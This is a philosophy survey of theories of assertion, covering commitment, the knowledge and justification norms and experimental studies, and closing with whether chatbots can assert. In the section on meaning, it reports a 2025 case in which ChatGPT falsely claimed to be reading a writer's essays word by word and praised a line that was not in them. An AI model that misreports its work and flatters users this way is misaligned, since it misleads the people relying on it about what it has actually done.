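Peter Pagin argues that there is more to assertion than commitment. Suppose someone solemnly announces that he is committing himself to the claim that there are black swans. He now has the commitment, so if taking on a commitment is the same as asserting, he has asserted that there are black swans. Pagin thinks he hasn't, because he has only announced his commitment, and the announcement would be accurate even if there were no black swans. Pagin makes the same objection to Brandom by imagining a speaker who says, "I hereby authorize you to claim whatever follows from *p*," and accepts responsibility for justifying *p*.

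According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, MacFarlane and Manuel García-Carpintero suggest that we can count the speaker as asserting that there are black swans if we distinguish what he says from what he asserts. This is less strange than it sounds. If a mechanic committed himself to the truth of the proposition that your brakes were safe, and they failed, you would probably say he had claimed they were safe.

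Philip Pegan replies that Pagin's examples count only against the claim that commitment is *enough* for assertion, so it could still be necessary. Cull agrees, and gives another reason to think it isn't enough. If a woman says that the rejection letter for her job application came today, her friends are entitled to ask what makes her think she applied, and to tell other people that she did. But she has taken it for granted that she applied, and hasn't asserted it. Alston had noticed a similar problem with orders, since a major who orders a private to polish her boots is committed to her having some. He therefore required the speaker to use a sentence that explicitly presents the claim. Cull keeps a version of this requirement and combines it with Brandom's licence and duty.

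Marsili's *mixed definition* is another combination. A speaker S asserts that *p* if and only if:

1. S utters an expression whose content is *p*;
2. S thereby presents *p* as true;
3. S thereby takes on a commitment to *p*, which includes both liability to blame and a duty to answer challenges.

Presenting *p* as true is correct only if *p* is true. If there are no black swans, a person who asserts that there are has made a mistake. Pagin's speaker hasn't, because he said that he was committing himself to the proposition, and he was. He could say without contradiction, "There are no black swans, but I hereby commit myself to the proposition that there are." A guess meets the first two conditions but fails the third, since "I don't know, I was guessing" is a fair answer to "How do you know?" Swearing that *p* meets all three, which seems right, because someone who swears that he didn't eat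 the chocolate has certainly claimed that he didn't.

The second condition doesn't require the hearer to believe the speaker. For Marsili, an assertion succeeds if it is true, whatever the speaker was trying to achieve. A lie is therefore unsuccessful as an assertion even if everyone believes it, and the nurse's statement succeeds if the surgeon was drinking, even though the panel doesn't believe her.

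### Why anyone would take on the commitment

If this is right, step 2 of the argument fails as an account of asserting. But it's odd to accept possible blame, and a duty to answer questions, for no purpose. Harris thinks that people take on commitments because of how these will affect what they and others do, and that commitments can't affect anyone who doesn't know about them. He imagines a speaker and hearer who share the delusion that the speaker said the opposite of what he said. The speaker's real commitment then doesn't affect how either of them behaves. Harris concludes that speakers have good reason to care more about what hearers believe than about the commitments themselves.

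This is a strong argument against thinking that speakers value commitments for their own sake, but the beliefs that matter may be about the commitment. Suppose a letting agent asks a prospective tenant whether she has a dog, and she says no. Many people with dogs have told him the same thing, so he has no opinion about whether it is true. He writes her answer down so that he can hold her to it if a dog damages the carpet. To get the flat, she needs him to know that she has given her word, but he doesn't have to believe that she has no dog.

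Harris also tries to derive the commitment from the speaker's intentions. On this account, people who talk in order to exchange information share the aim of leaving at least one of them better informed and nobody more misinformed. A speaker who asserts something she doesn't believe acts against that aim and deserves criticism. This explains much of ordinary conversation, and would mean that commitments often arise because people want to inform each other. The explanation seems to fit the tenant less well, since her answer would bind her even if she and the agent both thought of it as a formality. Green, who regards kinds of speech act as social institutions, lists several purposes they can serve, including passing on information, guaranteeing a course of action and changing who has power over whom.

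A speaker's purpose also affects the wording. Words like "probably" and "I think" reduce a speaker's commitment, so a doctor who is afraid of complaints has a reason to keep the "probably" that his patient ignores. He may even add so many qualifications that she learns nothing from him. A doctor who wants to be believed is tempted to sound surer than he is. Most doctors accept responsibility for what they say because they want to help their patients, and a patient who doesn't believe her doctor is hard to help. These doctors want to be believed for that reason, not because aiming at belief is part of what assertion is.

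## Assertion as an act governed by a norm

A doctor who tells a patient that her mole is harmless becomes answerable for the claim. We can also ask whether he was entitled to make it. Some philosophers think that one rule settles this for every assertion, and that an utterance is an assertion because the rule applies to it. They call such a rule a *constitutive norm*.

### Breaking a rule while playing the game

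It may seem odd to define an act by a rule that people can break while performing it. Nobody can break Searle's rule for checkmate this way, because if the king can escape, there is no checkmate. Marsili reports that the philosopher Marina Sbisà separates rules like this from maxims. Breaking such a rule makes the act void, while breaking a maxim leaves the act in place but makes it faulty. If a man who already has a wife goes through a wedding ceremony with someone else, the second marriage is void. But someone who promises to help you move house without intending to turn up has still made a promise.

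An assertion that breaks its norm is still an assertion. In football, a defender who catches the ball commits a foul because he is playing football, whereas a woman who catches a ball in her garden breaks no rule. The definition therefore requires only that the speaker be subject to the norm, whether or not she obeys it. If N is the norm of assertion, S asserts that *p* if and only if, in saying that *p*, S is subject to N.

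The idea comes from the British philosopher Timothy Williamson. In *Knowing and asserting* (1996), he admits that assertion may have no rules of this kind and may be more like a natural phenomenon than a game, but he supposes that it has them to see what this would explain. In the simplest version of the idea, assertion has only one such rule, which applies to nothing else. If people began to follow a different rule, they would be performing a different act. Guessing and guaranteeing, for example, also present something as true, but a guess has to meet a lower standard than an assertion, and a guarantee a higher one.

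Assertions have to meet other standards too, but not because they are assertions. It may be cruel to checkmate a child, or unwise to checkmate a gangster, although the rules of chess allow both. In the same way, you can betray a secret without breaking the norm of assertion. And if a murderer asks where your friend is, you might break the norm by lying and still do the right thing.

### Asserting only what you know

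Williamson's own proposal is the *knowledge norm*: one must assert *p* only if one knows *p*. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms*, he thinks knowledge gives a speaker the authority to assert, so asserting without knowing is like giving a command without authority. A passenger who orders everybody off a bus has still given an order, even though he lacked the authority to give it.

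Williamson offers three kinds of evidence, all about what sounds wrong or natural in conversation. The first involves a fair lottery with a million tickets and one prize. The draw has taken place, but neither of us has heard the result, and I tell you flatly, "Your ticket didn't win." My claim has a 99.9999 per cent chance of being true, yet it seems wrong for me to make it, and it would still seem wrong if there were more tickets. The knowledge norm explains this if nobody can know from the odds alone that a ticket has lost.

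The usual reply is that other accounts also explain why the lottery remark seems wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points to the view, from section 4, that asserters represent themselves as knowing what they say. On that view, the remark is wrong because it would mislead you into thinking I had seen the result. Some people also see nothing wrong with the remark. Graham (2023), in *Knowledge is Not Our Norm of Assertion*, notes that even Matthew Benton, who defends the knowledge norm, gives lottery cases little weight for this reason.

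Williamson's second piece of evidence is a variant of Moore's absurd sentence from section 4: "It is raining, but I don't know that it is raining." According to the knowledge norm, a speaker could properly assert it only if she knew the whole of it, which is impossible:

1. Suppose she knows that it is raining and that she doesn't know that it is raining.
2. Then she knows that it is raining.
3. She also knows that she doesn't know that it is raining.
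4. Nobody can know something false, so from line 3, she doesn't know that it is raining. This contradicts line 2.

Ernest Sosa objects that "It is raining, but I don't know whether I know that it is raining" sounds bad too. The knowledge norm doesn't explain why, because people can know something without knowing that they know it. There may also be a purely linguistic explanation for why "It is raining, but I don't know that it is" sounds bad. Graham describes Peter van Elswyk's suggestion that an English declarative sentence contains a silent "I know", much like the "I believe" a speaker might add aloud at the end of a sentence. If so, the speaker contradicts what her first few words conveyed. Graham doesn't defend the suggestion, but it shows that speakers could represent themselves as knowing without a rule requiring them to know.

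The third piece of evidence is that "How do you know?" is a natural response to almost any assertion, even one that has nothing to do with the speaker. If speakers may assert only what they know, the question asks them to show that they had the right to speak. The main reply is that giving good reasons is enough to answer it. Nobody says, "Yes, I see that you have excellent reasons to believe it, but how do you *know*?" People also ask "Are you sure?", and by the same argument this would show that we may assert only what we are certain of. (The philosopher Jason Stanley has in fact proposed a certainty norm.)

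John Turri, an experimental philosopher who defends the knowledge norm, points out that "Do you know what time it is?" works as well as "What time is it?" for getting someone to tell you the time. He also notes that "Sorry, I don't know" is a good response when someone asks how many litres are in a gallon, although the question wasn't about you. If the knowledge norm is correct, you are explaining that you aren't in a position to answer. But "I'm not sure" and "I've no idea" would be just as good, so this may show only that people who ask questions hope to find someone who knows.

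### Weaker norms, and cases that separate them

The other main proposals ask less of the speaker:

- The *truth norm*: assert *p* only if *p* is true.
- The *justification norm*: assert *p* only if it is reasonable for you to believe *p*.
- The *belief norm*: assert *p* only if you believe *p*.

Some philosophers combine the last two and require the speaker to have a justified belief. The knowledge and truth norms are *factive*, meaning they never permit a false assertion, while the others sometimes do.

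Four cases from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy show how these norms differ. In the first, you walk into a café, look at the clock, and tell someone that it is 4.35. You are right, but the clock stopped several days ago and you happened to look at the right moment. Your belief is true and reasonable, but most philosophers would say that you don't know the time.

In the second case, a friend asks whether you have any pets, and you say that you have a cat at home. Unknown to you, burglars have just taken everything in your house, including the cat. Your assertion is false, though you had good reason to believe it.

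The third case, from Jennifer Lackey, is about Stella, a teacher who firmly believes in creationism even though she recognises that the evidence for evolution is stronger. She tells her pupils that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*, because she thinks a teacher should teach what the evidence supports. Lackey calls this a *selfless assertion*. Stella doesn't believe what she says, so she doesn't know it either.

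Finally, suppose your friend asks about pets, and you decide to lie and say you don't have any. Because of the burglars, this is true.

| Case | Knowledge | Truth | Justification | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped clock | Forbids | Permits | Permits | Permits |
| Stolen cat | Forbids | Forbids | Permits | Permits |
| Stella | Forbids | Permits | Permits | Forbids |
| Lie that happens to be true | Forbids | Permits | Forbids | Forbids |

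The first three speakers seem to have done nothing wrong, and the liar seems to have done something wrong. Only the justification norm gives that result, and only if it doesn't also require belief, since Stella would break a norm that did. Another problem with the belief norm is that it permits people to assert their hunches.

Defenders of the knowledge norm reply that you can break a rule reasonably. On this view, the cat owner shouldn't have said that he had a cat at home, but nobody should blame him, because he had good reason to think he was obeying the rule. Keith DeRose calls such an assertion improper in a primary sense and proper in a secondary one. *Asserting as Commitment to Knowing* (Milić 2015) supports the knowledge norm by looking at what speakers do when they discover a mistake. They take back what they said, or they admit that they didn't know it. The customer in the café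 might well say, "Oh, I didn't actually know that," when somebody tells him about the clock, and this suggests that something was wrong with his assertion after all.

DeRose's distinction makes these norms hard to test, because a theory's defenders can say that our reaction to an apparent counterexample is about whether to blame the speaker. But the justification norm doesn't explain what seems wrong with a false assertion, such as telling a friend about a cat that isn't there. Marsili (2024), in *Truth the rule or the aim of assertion*, can explain this by treating truth as an assertion's purported aim rather than a rule. A false assertion then fails much as a shot that hits the post does, without breaking any rule.

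How much justification a speaker needs may also depend on who is listening. Suppose you have defrosted a curry that you remember making for a vegan dinner a month ago, but you aren't certain. You could reasonably tell a guest who mildly dislikes cheese that there is no cheese in it, but not a guest whom cheese could kill. Mikkel Gerken and Rachel McKinnon have both proposed justification norms that vary with the context in this way. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Assertion* raises a difficulty for this kind of view. If the norm is what makes an act an assertion, and the norm varies between conversations, it is unclear why all these acts are assertions.) You need more justification with the second guest because of what might happen to her if she ate the curry. The norm doesn't require you to want either guest to believe you.

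### Asking people what a speaker should say

Philosophers at first relied on their own reactions to these cases. Turri began asking other people in *The test of truth* (2013). His 66 American participants read about Maria, who owns so many watches that she keeps an inventory, which she knows to be extremely accurate but not perfect. A dinner guest asks whether she has a 1990 Rolex Submariner, and the inventory says that she does. Half the participants were told that the inventory was right, and half that it was wrong this time. Turri then asked whether Maria should tell her guest that she has the watch. Only 3 per cent said that she shouldn't when the inventory was right, compared with over 80 per cent when it was wrong, although her evidence was the same in both cases.

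Four more experiments with Maria gave similar results. In one, with 105 participants, the person asking was a curious neighbour, an insurance appraiser or a federal prosecutor. The proportion who said that Maria shouldn't make the false statement was 71, 65 and 74 per cent respectively, so the seriousness of a mistake made little difference. In another, 116 participants chose her answer from a list of seven. When the inventory was wrong, the most popular choice was to follow it but add "probably". If it wrongly listed a watch, for example, she would say, "I probably do have one."

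Two later studies changed the question. Kneer (2018), in *The norm of assertion*, pointed out that something can be permissible without being what you should do. Being allowed to wear jeans to a wedding, for example, doesn't mean that you should. He tested 337 people on a story about June, who reads the time from a station clock that has stopped, and 350 on a story about Bob, who thinks his friend Jill drives an American car when she has recently bought a German one. Reuter and Brössel (2018), in *No Knowledge Required*, gave 213 people a version of Turri's story with a database in place of the inventory. Only some of them read that Maria knew the database was fallible.

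The table gives the proportion of people who approved of the speaker's assertion when it was false but she, or Bob, had good reason to believe it.

| Study and story | "Should" | "Permitted" or "appropriate" |
|---|---|---|
| Turri: watch | Under 20% | – |
| Reuter and Brössel: watch, with a warning about errors | 18.5% | 76.9% |
| Reuter and Brössel: watch, without the warning | 62.5% | 87.8% |
| Kneer: stopped clock showing the wrong time | 65% | 85% |
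| Kneer: car | 65% | 90% |

Kneer also tested a version in which the stopped clock happened to show the right time. Only about a third of the participants thought June knew the time, but well over 90 per cent approved of her saying it, whichever question he asked. This counts against the knowledge norm in particular, not just against factive norms.

Reuter and Brössel then compared truth with justification directly. In one of their stories, Maria says that her Rolex is in her safe, where she recently saw it, but a burglar has taken it. Of the 44 people who read this story, 90.9 per cent thought that she was permitted to say so. Another 43 people read a version in which Maria had forgotten that she owned the watch and said that it wasn't in the safe, which was true because a burglar had taken it. Only 25.6 per cent thought that she was permitted to say that. For a second pair of stories, about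 whether a friend was at a party, the figures were 81.0 and 17.1 per cent.

### Two readings of "should"

It was still unclear why so many of Turri's participants had said that Maria shouldn't answer yes. In *Should I say that?*, Marsili and Wiegmann (2021) argued that the participants had taken "should" in a way Turri didn't intend. If your horse has just lost, a friend may tell you that you should have backed the grey. He means that backing the grey would have got you what you wanted, not that you broke a rule. Marsili and Wiegmann call this the *teleological* reading and contrast it with the *deontological* one, which is about what the rules require.

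Graham reports that in their first experiment they repeated Turri's, and 180 of 202 participants (89 per cent) said Maria shouldn't tell her guest that she has the watch. They then asked those 180 why. Half could choose as many of three reasons as they liked, and 91 per cent chose the reason that she would fail in her intention to tell the truth, 10 per cent that she would violate the norms of conversation, and 2 per cent that her guest would suffer bad consequences. The other half had to say whether she would only fail in her intention or would also break a rule, and 64 per cent said she would only fail in her intention.

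In a further experiment Marsili and Wiegmann changed the tenses in the story, among other things, so that most people took "should" to be about rules. Most participants then approved of the false but reasonable assertion. This makes sense, because someone who reads that Maria is about to answer, and who knows that the watch isn't there, will naturally want to stop her. (Marsili and Wiegmann left out the warning about errors, and 89 per cent still said no. So the warning can't be the whole explanation for Turri's results, though it made a large difference in Reuter and Brössel's study.)

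*Norms of assertion in the United States, Germany, and Japan* (Kneer 2021) extended the research to other languages. The first study, with 461 people, reused the story about Jill's car and asked whether Bob should say that it was American. Even with this wording, 80 per cent of Americans, 75 per cent of Germans and 83 per cent of Japanese said yes when that was false. In the second study, with 575 people, Carlos tells a woman at an airport that her flight leaves from gate 24. When he had read this on the departures list, at least 96 per cent in each country approved. When he only had a hunch, 12 per cent of Americans, 7 per cent of Germans and 2 per cent of Japanese did. The hunch results count against the belief norm, since Carlos believed what he said.

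Defenders of factive norms can still say that people were excusing the speaker. Turri had found some support for this in 2013. He told participants about Doreen, who drives at 60 miles an hour in a 55 zone because a mechanic has accidentally made her speedometer inaccurate. They all agreed that she was over the limit, but only 49 per cent said that her speed was incorrect in any sense. He told others about Robert, who says that there is a silver dollar in his library just after a thief has taken it, and 46 per cent said that his statement was incorrect in any sense. Turri concluded that people think a reasonable false statement breaks a rule but has a good excuse.

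Kneer and Marsili, in *The truth about assertion and retraction*, reply that excuses lead only about half of people to deny that anyone broke a rule, whereas much larger majorities approve of reasonable false assertions. When Marsili and Wiegmann let participants say that the speaker had broken a rule inadvertently, almost nobody did. Turri still defends his view in *Truth, Fallibility, and Justification*, where he reports a failed attempt to replicate some of his critics' results and argues that people's standard of justification for an assertion depends on whether the assertion is true.

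On balance, the experiments suggest that people think a speaker needs good reasons for an assertion but doesn't have to be right. The results don't quite refute Williamson, because people might enforce a more lenient rule than the one that defines the act. Graham compares this to professional basketball, where referees rarely enforce the rules against contact. There may also be no special rule for assertion. Greenberg argues in *No norm of assertion* that the ordinary moral, prudential and cooperative norms on action are enough.

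### Obeying the norm without caring about the hearer

Each of the norms so far relates the speaker to what she says, by requiring, for example, that she know it or have good reasons for it. None of them concerns what the hearer comes to believe. A land registry clerk who knows that a field belongs to Mrs Hale, and says so when asked, has done everything the knowledge norm requires, whether or not the person who asked believes him.

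A speaker can obey these norms even if she hopes that nobody will believe her. Stella may privately hope that her pupils remain creationists and still satisfy the justification norm. If Pavel, on the train from Moscow, tells Trofim the truth in order to mislead him, he satisfies every norm in the table, since he knows he is going to Pinsk. So if one of these norms defines assertion, step 2 of the argument is false of assertion, because being subject to a rule about what you may say doesn't involve intending anyone to believe it.

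Hearers help explain why a community would want such a norm. Reuter and Brössel point out that how readily we should trust what people tell us depends on what the norm requires them to have, such as knowledge, before they say it. If everyone asserted only what they knew, we could believe almost anything we heard. But people can follow a rule without sharing its purpose. Speed limits protect pedestrians, for example, and a driver can obey them because she doesn't want a fine.

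The Spanish philosopher Manuel García-Carpintero includes the hearer in the norm of assertion. Under his *knowledge-transmission norm*, one must assert *p* only if one's audience thereby comes to be in a position to know *p*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he prefers this to Williamson's version because it brings out the social function of language, and Hinchman has proposed something similar.

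Being in a position to know something differs from believing it. Suppose an honest mechanic who has just measured Ana's brakes tells her that they are worn. She has no good reason to doubt him, but she doesn't believe him because she read in her horoscope that she should trust nobody this week. She is still in a position to know that her brakes are worn, because she only has to take his word for it. Her brother believes that his own brakes are fine because a fortune-teller told him so. Even if he is right, the fortune-teller hasn't put him in a position to know it.

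So García-Carpintero's norm requires a speaker to consider the hearer, but not to aim at being believed. The mechanic has to use a language that Ana understands and speak loudly enough for her to hear. If he had lied to her about her brakes last year, she would have good reason to doubt him, and he might have to show her the worn pads. The father in section 1 did something similar when he handed his daughter the torch, but he would have gone on trying until she believed him. The mechanic has met the norm once Ana has good enough reason to believe him, even if she still prefers her horoscope.

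The norm seems too strict for some of the speakers in earlier sections. The examinee who says "1815" doesn't put the examiner in a position to know the date, because the examiner already knew it. The nurse who reports the surgeon's drinking may not put the panel in a position to know about it, if they have good but misleading reasons to trust the surgeon. Both still made assertions, since breaking the norm doesn't undo the act, but it would be harsh to say that either spoke improperly. Perhaps the norm fits telling better than assertion in general, because a person who tells you something is trying to let you know it.

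### Choosing among permitted truths

A woman arrives at a station at ten in the evening and asks a guard when the last train to Leeds leaves. He knows that it leaves at 23.40, that it leaves before midnight, that it has four carriages, and that there is an earlier train at 22.10. He may assert any of these things under any of the norms, including García-Carpintero's, but only "23.40" is much use to her. "There's one at 22.10" is true, but if he says it, she will probably run for a train she needn't catch, and a guard who wanted an empty platform might say it for that reason.

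All these norms have the form "assert *p* only if ...". They only forbid assertions, so someone who never says anything obeys them. As Reuter and Brössel note, knowing something doesn't imply that you should assert it. So a norm of assertion can't by itself explain why an answer is useful, because it doesn't determine which of the many permitted truths the speaker should choose.

This also limits how far the norms protect hearers from speakers who choose words for their effect, as step 4 gives a speaker who aims at belief a reason to do. The norms do rule out some choices. The doctor knows only that one in fifty moles like his patient's is dangerous. He is in much the same position as someone who knows only the odds in a lottery, so under the knowledge norm he can't tell her flatly that hers is harmless. But he can say that forty-nine in fifty are harmless, or that one in fifty could kill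 her. He knows that both are true, and he can choose between them according to whether he wants her to go home happy or to book an operation.

We could add a rule that speakers should answer the question. Grice thought that people in conversation expect each other to be as informative as the occasion requires, and the guard who says "23.40" meets that expectation. He only has to look at the question, and needn't care whether the person asking believes him. The doctor's task is harder, because "Is it dangerous?" doesn't settle whether he should mention the odds, the operation, or how quickly such moles change. To choose well, he has to think about what his patient is trying to decide. He could pick whatever would help her most *if* she believed it, and leave it to her whether to believe it. If that is a sentence with "probably" in it, she will ignore it, so his answer won't help her even though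 he chose it well.

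## Whether answering machines assert anything

A red traffic light means that traffic has to stop, but it would be odd to say that anybody meant this by a particular change of the light. In 1957, Grice suggested that a thing has nonnatural meaning roughly when somebody means something by it, but he admitted that traffic lights didn't quite fit. He thought it would be very unnatural to say that the Corporation (the town council) meant by the red light that the traffic was to stop, yet there still seemed to be "some sort of reference to somebody's intentions".

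With a traffic light, we can find the people who had these intentions. Somebody decided what red would mean, and somebody put the light at the junction so that drivers would stop. Such people are harder to find with a chatbot. Chatbots run on *large language models*, programs that developers first train to predict how a text continues and then usually train further to give answers that people find useful. If a woman asks a chatbot when the last train to Leeds leaves and it outputs "23.40", nobody at the company that built it chose that answer or knows that she received it.

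Step 1 of the argument treats such an answer as telling. Telling is a kind of assertion, so if chatbots can't assert anything, they can't tell anyone anything either.

### Whether the words mean anything

Some philosophers think that a chatbot's outputs don't even have a meaning. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that what a sentence means on a given occasion depends on the speaker's intentions. Suppose Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the animal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, so they think she is talking about sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what Sita said was false, because she was talking about the animal.

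Hattiangadi and Schoubye also discuss the sentences "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses." Either woman could be wearing the glasses. If a language model outputs these sentences without intending anything, they argue, nothing determines which woman the second sentence is about. Even words that seem unambiguous need an intention to fix their meaning. "There is something in the boot" may be about a car in British English but is about footwear in Canadian English, so the speaker's intentions have to determine which variety of English she is speaking. Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that language models have no such intentions, and conclude that the models' outputs are meaningless.

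Matthew Stone and Una Stojnić reach the opposite conclusion in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*. If a user asks Anthropic's chatbot Claude for the capital of Spain and it outputs "Madrid is the capital of Spain", they think the sentence has its ordinary English meaning and is true. They don't claim that Claude means anything by it. On their view, meaning depends on social conventions and on the mechanics of producing language, and even people sometimes produce words that differ from what they had in mind.

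Their main example is a 2025 conversation in which the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. She asked whether it was really reading them. ChatGPT had not retrieved any of the essays, but it output "I am actually reading them—every word" and praised a line that wasn't in her essay. Guinzburg objected that she hadn't written the line, and her objection makes sense only if ChatGPT's sentences meant something that could be false.

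This seems a good reason to side with Stone and Stojnić. The problem of ambiguity also affects answers to questions less than it affects unprompted sentences. When Hattiangadi and Schoubye discuss the word "tall", they set aside outputs that take their standard of comparison from the user's prompt. If a man asks whether Malik is tall for a five-year-old and the chatbot outputs "Malik is quite tall", his question settles the comparison. The asker's words could often settle what "bat" and "boot" mean in the same way.

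But a meaningful sentence isn't necessarily an assertion, as the person testing a microphone in section 1 showed.

### Describing the world and having something to lose

Chatbots do more than the microphone tester did. Williams and Bayne (2024) point out in *Chatting with Bots* that people keep using chatbots partly because their outputs are often informative, so informing people may be part of what chatbots are for. People also worry about falsehoods in a chatbot's report but not in a short story they asked it for, which suggests they think only the report presents things as facts. When a user challenges a claim, a chatbot can also give reasons for it or withdraw it, which is much of what commitment theorists expect of speakers.

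Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, set two requirements for an AI system to assert something. The first is that its outputs have a *descriptive function*, which roughly means they are supposed to be true. A model that has only learned to predict text doesn't meet this requirement, because its function is to produce likely text, whether or not it is true. Developers may give it a descriptive function by training it further for correctness, or for agreement with reliable sources.

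The other requirement is that the people who deal with the system can *sanction* it. According to Williams and Bayne, this means that hearers keep track of how credible the speaker is, the speaker is sensitive to this tracking, and losing credibility is bad for the speaker. Users can keep track of a chatbot's mistakes, and training on people's ratings may make it sensitive to them. But Butlin and Viebahn think that present chatbots have no interests, so nothing can be good or bad for them. To have interests, a system would probably have to be conscious or care about something.

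In one thought experiment, a thermometer has a button that people press when it gives a wrong reading. After enough presses, it cleans and recalibrates itself. People can keep track of its errors, and it responds to them, but when it displays 19 degrees, it doesn't seem to be asserting that the room is at that temperature.

That's right, but the thermometer also can't give reasons for its reading, withdraw it, or put the same number in a story, so our reaction to it may not show that interests are what matters. Human speakers with nothing to lose are another problem. A man might leave a letter for his family to open after his death. If they stop believing him then, it can hardly be bad for him, but he has certainly asserted what the letter says. Butlin and Viebahn could reply that they require only that others *can* sanction the speaker, and that people could have sanctioned the man while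 he was alive. Or they could require only that the speaker deserve blame, like the chef in section 5 whom nobody would ever catch. The chatbot would probably still fail this requirement, because it's hard to see how something with no interests could deserve blame.

### Intentions about other minds

On Grice's account, a speaker must have an intention about what the hearer will believe. In *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, Tiehen allows that language models might have some intentions but argues that they can't have intentions about other minds.

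He starts from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's claim that nobody can learn what causes what from statistics alone. Church records from Murcia, Spain, for 1600 to 1836 show that rain was 71 per cent more likely on a day when there had been prayers for it within the past month. The economists who studied the records think that long droughts tended to end in rain and also made people pray. But the statistics would also fit if the prayers had brought the rain, so we can't choose between the two explanations without making some causal assumptions.

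Tiehen thinks that language models learn only statistics from their training text, so they don't understand causation. But having the concept of belief involves understanding what beliefs cause. For example, a woman who believes it is raining and wants to stay dry will take an umbrella. So on his view, language models lack the concept of belief and can't intend anyone to believe anything. If a church in Murcia used a chatbot to answer prayer requests, the chatbot wouldn't be praying when it output "Please God, make it rain" during a drought.

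Models do well on tests of understanding other minds, and Tiehen has to explain why. In one test, Alice puts a photo in a shared folder and Bob moves it without telling her. OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 correctly answered that Alice would look for the photo where she had left it. In another study, GPT-4 correctly answered 93 per cent of questions involving six layers of thoughts about other people's thoughts, compared with 82 per cent for people. Tiehen suggests that models learn how words such as "believe" and "want" go together in text, without understanding the states these words describe.

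That could explain the test results, but his claim about causation is open to doubt. Unlike rainfall records, text contains people's causal conclusions, including the economists' conclusion about Murcia. Developers also train chatbots by having them produce answers and reinforcing the ones that raters prefer, which is more like trying things out than reading statistics. Tiehen acknowledges that Pearl's claim is controversial and says he is working out what would follow if it were true. He also accepts that his argument may fail if assertion only requires expressing a belief, because a speaker might be able to do that without having the concept of belief.

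Some evidence suggests that models have states that work a little like beliefs and intentions. Williams and Bayne describe an experiment by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, who found patterns of activity inside two models that tracked whether a statement was true. When they altered this activity, the models treated false statements as true and true ones as false. Other researchers found internal states that set off particular tasks, such as translating a text into Spanish. But even if such a state is a kind of intention, it's an intention to translate, not to make anybody believe something.

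### Whether a chatbot can cooperate

Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, argues that chatbots can't assert because they can't cooperate. Assertion, as he uses the word, has to be able to pass on knowledge through cooperation. A good conversational partner shows what he calls *discursive respect*, which means taking proper account of what you want from the conversation when deciding what to say, and acting accordingly. If someone shows you this respect, you owe them the same, because otherwise you are taking advantage of them. Almotahari thinks that we owe chatbots no such respect, and concludes that they have none for us and aren't cooperative speakers.

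People who think that machines can assert often mention airport loudspeakers. If an employee asserts something when she announces a gate change, they argue, then a computer asserts it too when it makes the same announcement, since passengers learn the same thing from both. Almotahari replies that passengers may learn it in different ways. They can take the employee's word for it, but they may learn it from the computer as they would learn the time from a reliable clock.

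The weak point in Almotahari's argument is the claim about what we owe chatbots. It seems easier to find out whether a chatbot takes account of what its users want than whether they owe it anything. If it did turn out to take account of what they want, users might conclude that cooperation doesn't always create a debt, at least when the other party has no purposes of its own. He also says that his use of "assertion" is partly a matter of choice, and that others might use it more widely. A wider sense could cover the press officer in section 3, who wasn't trying to help the reporters find anything out.

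### Answering on somebody's behalf

Perhaps people assert things through chatbots. Philip Nickel compares machine speech to a father sending his eight-year-old daughter to buy a bag of flour. The request she makes is her father's. On this view, the chatbot is a *proxy*, and either a person or company is responsible for what it outputs, or nobody is.

This works well in some cases. Mitchell Green and Jan Michel discuss a police department that uses an AI system to issue traffic fines. The department implicitly endorses whatever the system issues, so it makes sense to say that the department has fined the driver. A bank could do something similar by promising to honour whatever its chatbot outputs about its fees.

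The proxy view works less well for a general-purpose chatbot because, as Williams and Bayne point out, it's unclear whose assertion the chatbot would be making. Nobody at the company has endorsed "23.40" as the time of the last train. They also borrow an objection from Butlin and Viebahn. A proxy who only reads out a script isn't asserting anything, but chatbots seem to do more than that, because they compose their own answers. A proxy who is free to choose the words does assert something, namely what the person they represent believes. But such a proxy needs all the abilities that assertion requires, and the proxy view was supposed to work without showing that chatbots have them.

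Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, also thinks proxies can't explain conversations with advanced chatbots. He imagines a future version of Amazon's assistant Alexa that keeps learning from its owner. If you use it to order chocolate and get socks, Amazon owes you an apology. But if it wrongly outputs that the sun is shining, Löhr thinks you can't reasonably blame Amazon, because the machine needs time to learn and Amazon can't control each sentence it produces. He calls this a *responsibility gap*, because we would normally hold somebody responsible but there is nobody we can appropriately hold responsible. He doesn't think a company's general legal duties can close the gap, because a speaker owes the truth to the particular person they are talking to.

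Löhr concludes that we must either extend the idea of responsibility to some chatbots or accept that they don't really speak. He prefers to extend it, because he thinks we would otherwise have no language for describing what they do. That seems too pessimistic. We can say that a clock is wrong without thinking that anyone has asserted the wrong time. A company can be to blame for selling an unreliable source of information, even if it didn't assert every falsehood the source produced.

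Another suggestion is that users are playing make-believe. According to Williams and Bayne, the philosopher Fintan Mallory thinks we treat a chatbot as a fictional character who can assert things, much as children might treat a cardboard box as a fire engine. They object that, on this view, a chatbot is a better prop than a calculator but no more of a speaker.

### Asserting to some degree

Williams and Bayne prefer a middle position. When a father asks his toddler what she did today and she says, "Zoo!", it's hard to say whether she has asserted that she went to the zoo. She may have only a vague idea of what a zoo is and of what her father already knows, and she doesn't much care whether people find her unreliable. But she can learn from correction, as when somebody tells her that the animal she called a dinosaur is a rhinoceros. Williams and Bayne call what she does *proto-assertion*,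 which has some of the features of assertion, or has them only partly.

They think that chatbots also make proto-assertions, though with a different mixture of abilities from a toddler's. A chatbot may understand many concepts, and the norms of assertion, better than a toddler does, and most leading systems now process images and sound as well as text. Green and Michel deny that anyone can partly perform a speech act, since a person has either made a bet or hasn't. But a child doesn't seem to become able to assert things at a definite moment, as two people do when they make a bet.

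Proto-assertion may not require a communicative intention. Williams and Bayne suggest that some sensitivity to what the audience knows and needs to know may be enough. If so, a chatbot could make proto-assertions without aiming at anyone's belief, even if Grice is right about adults.

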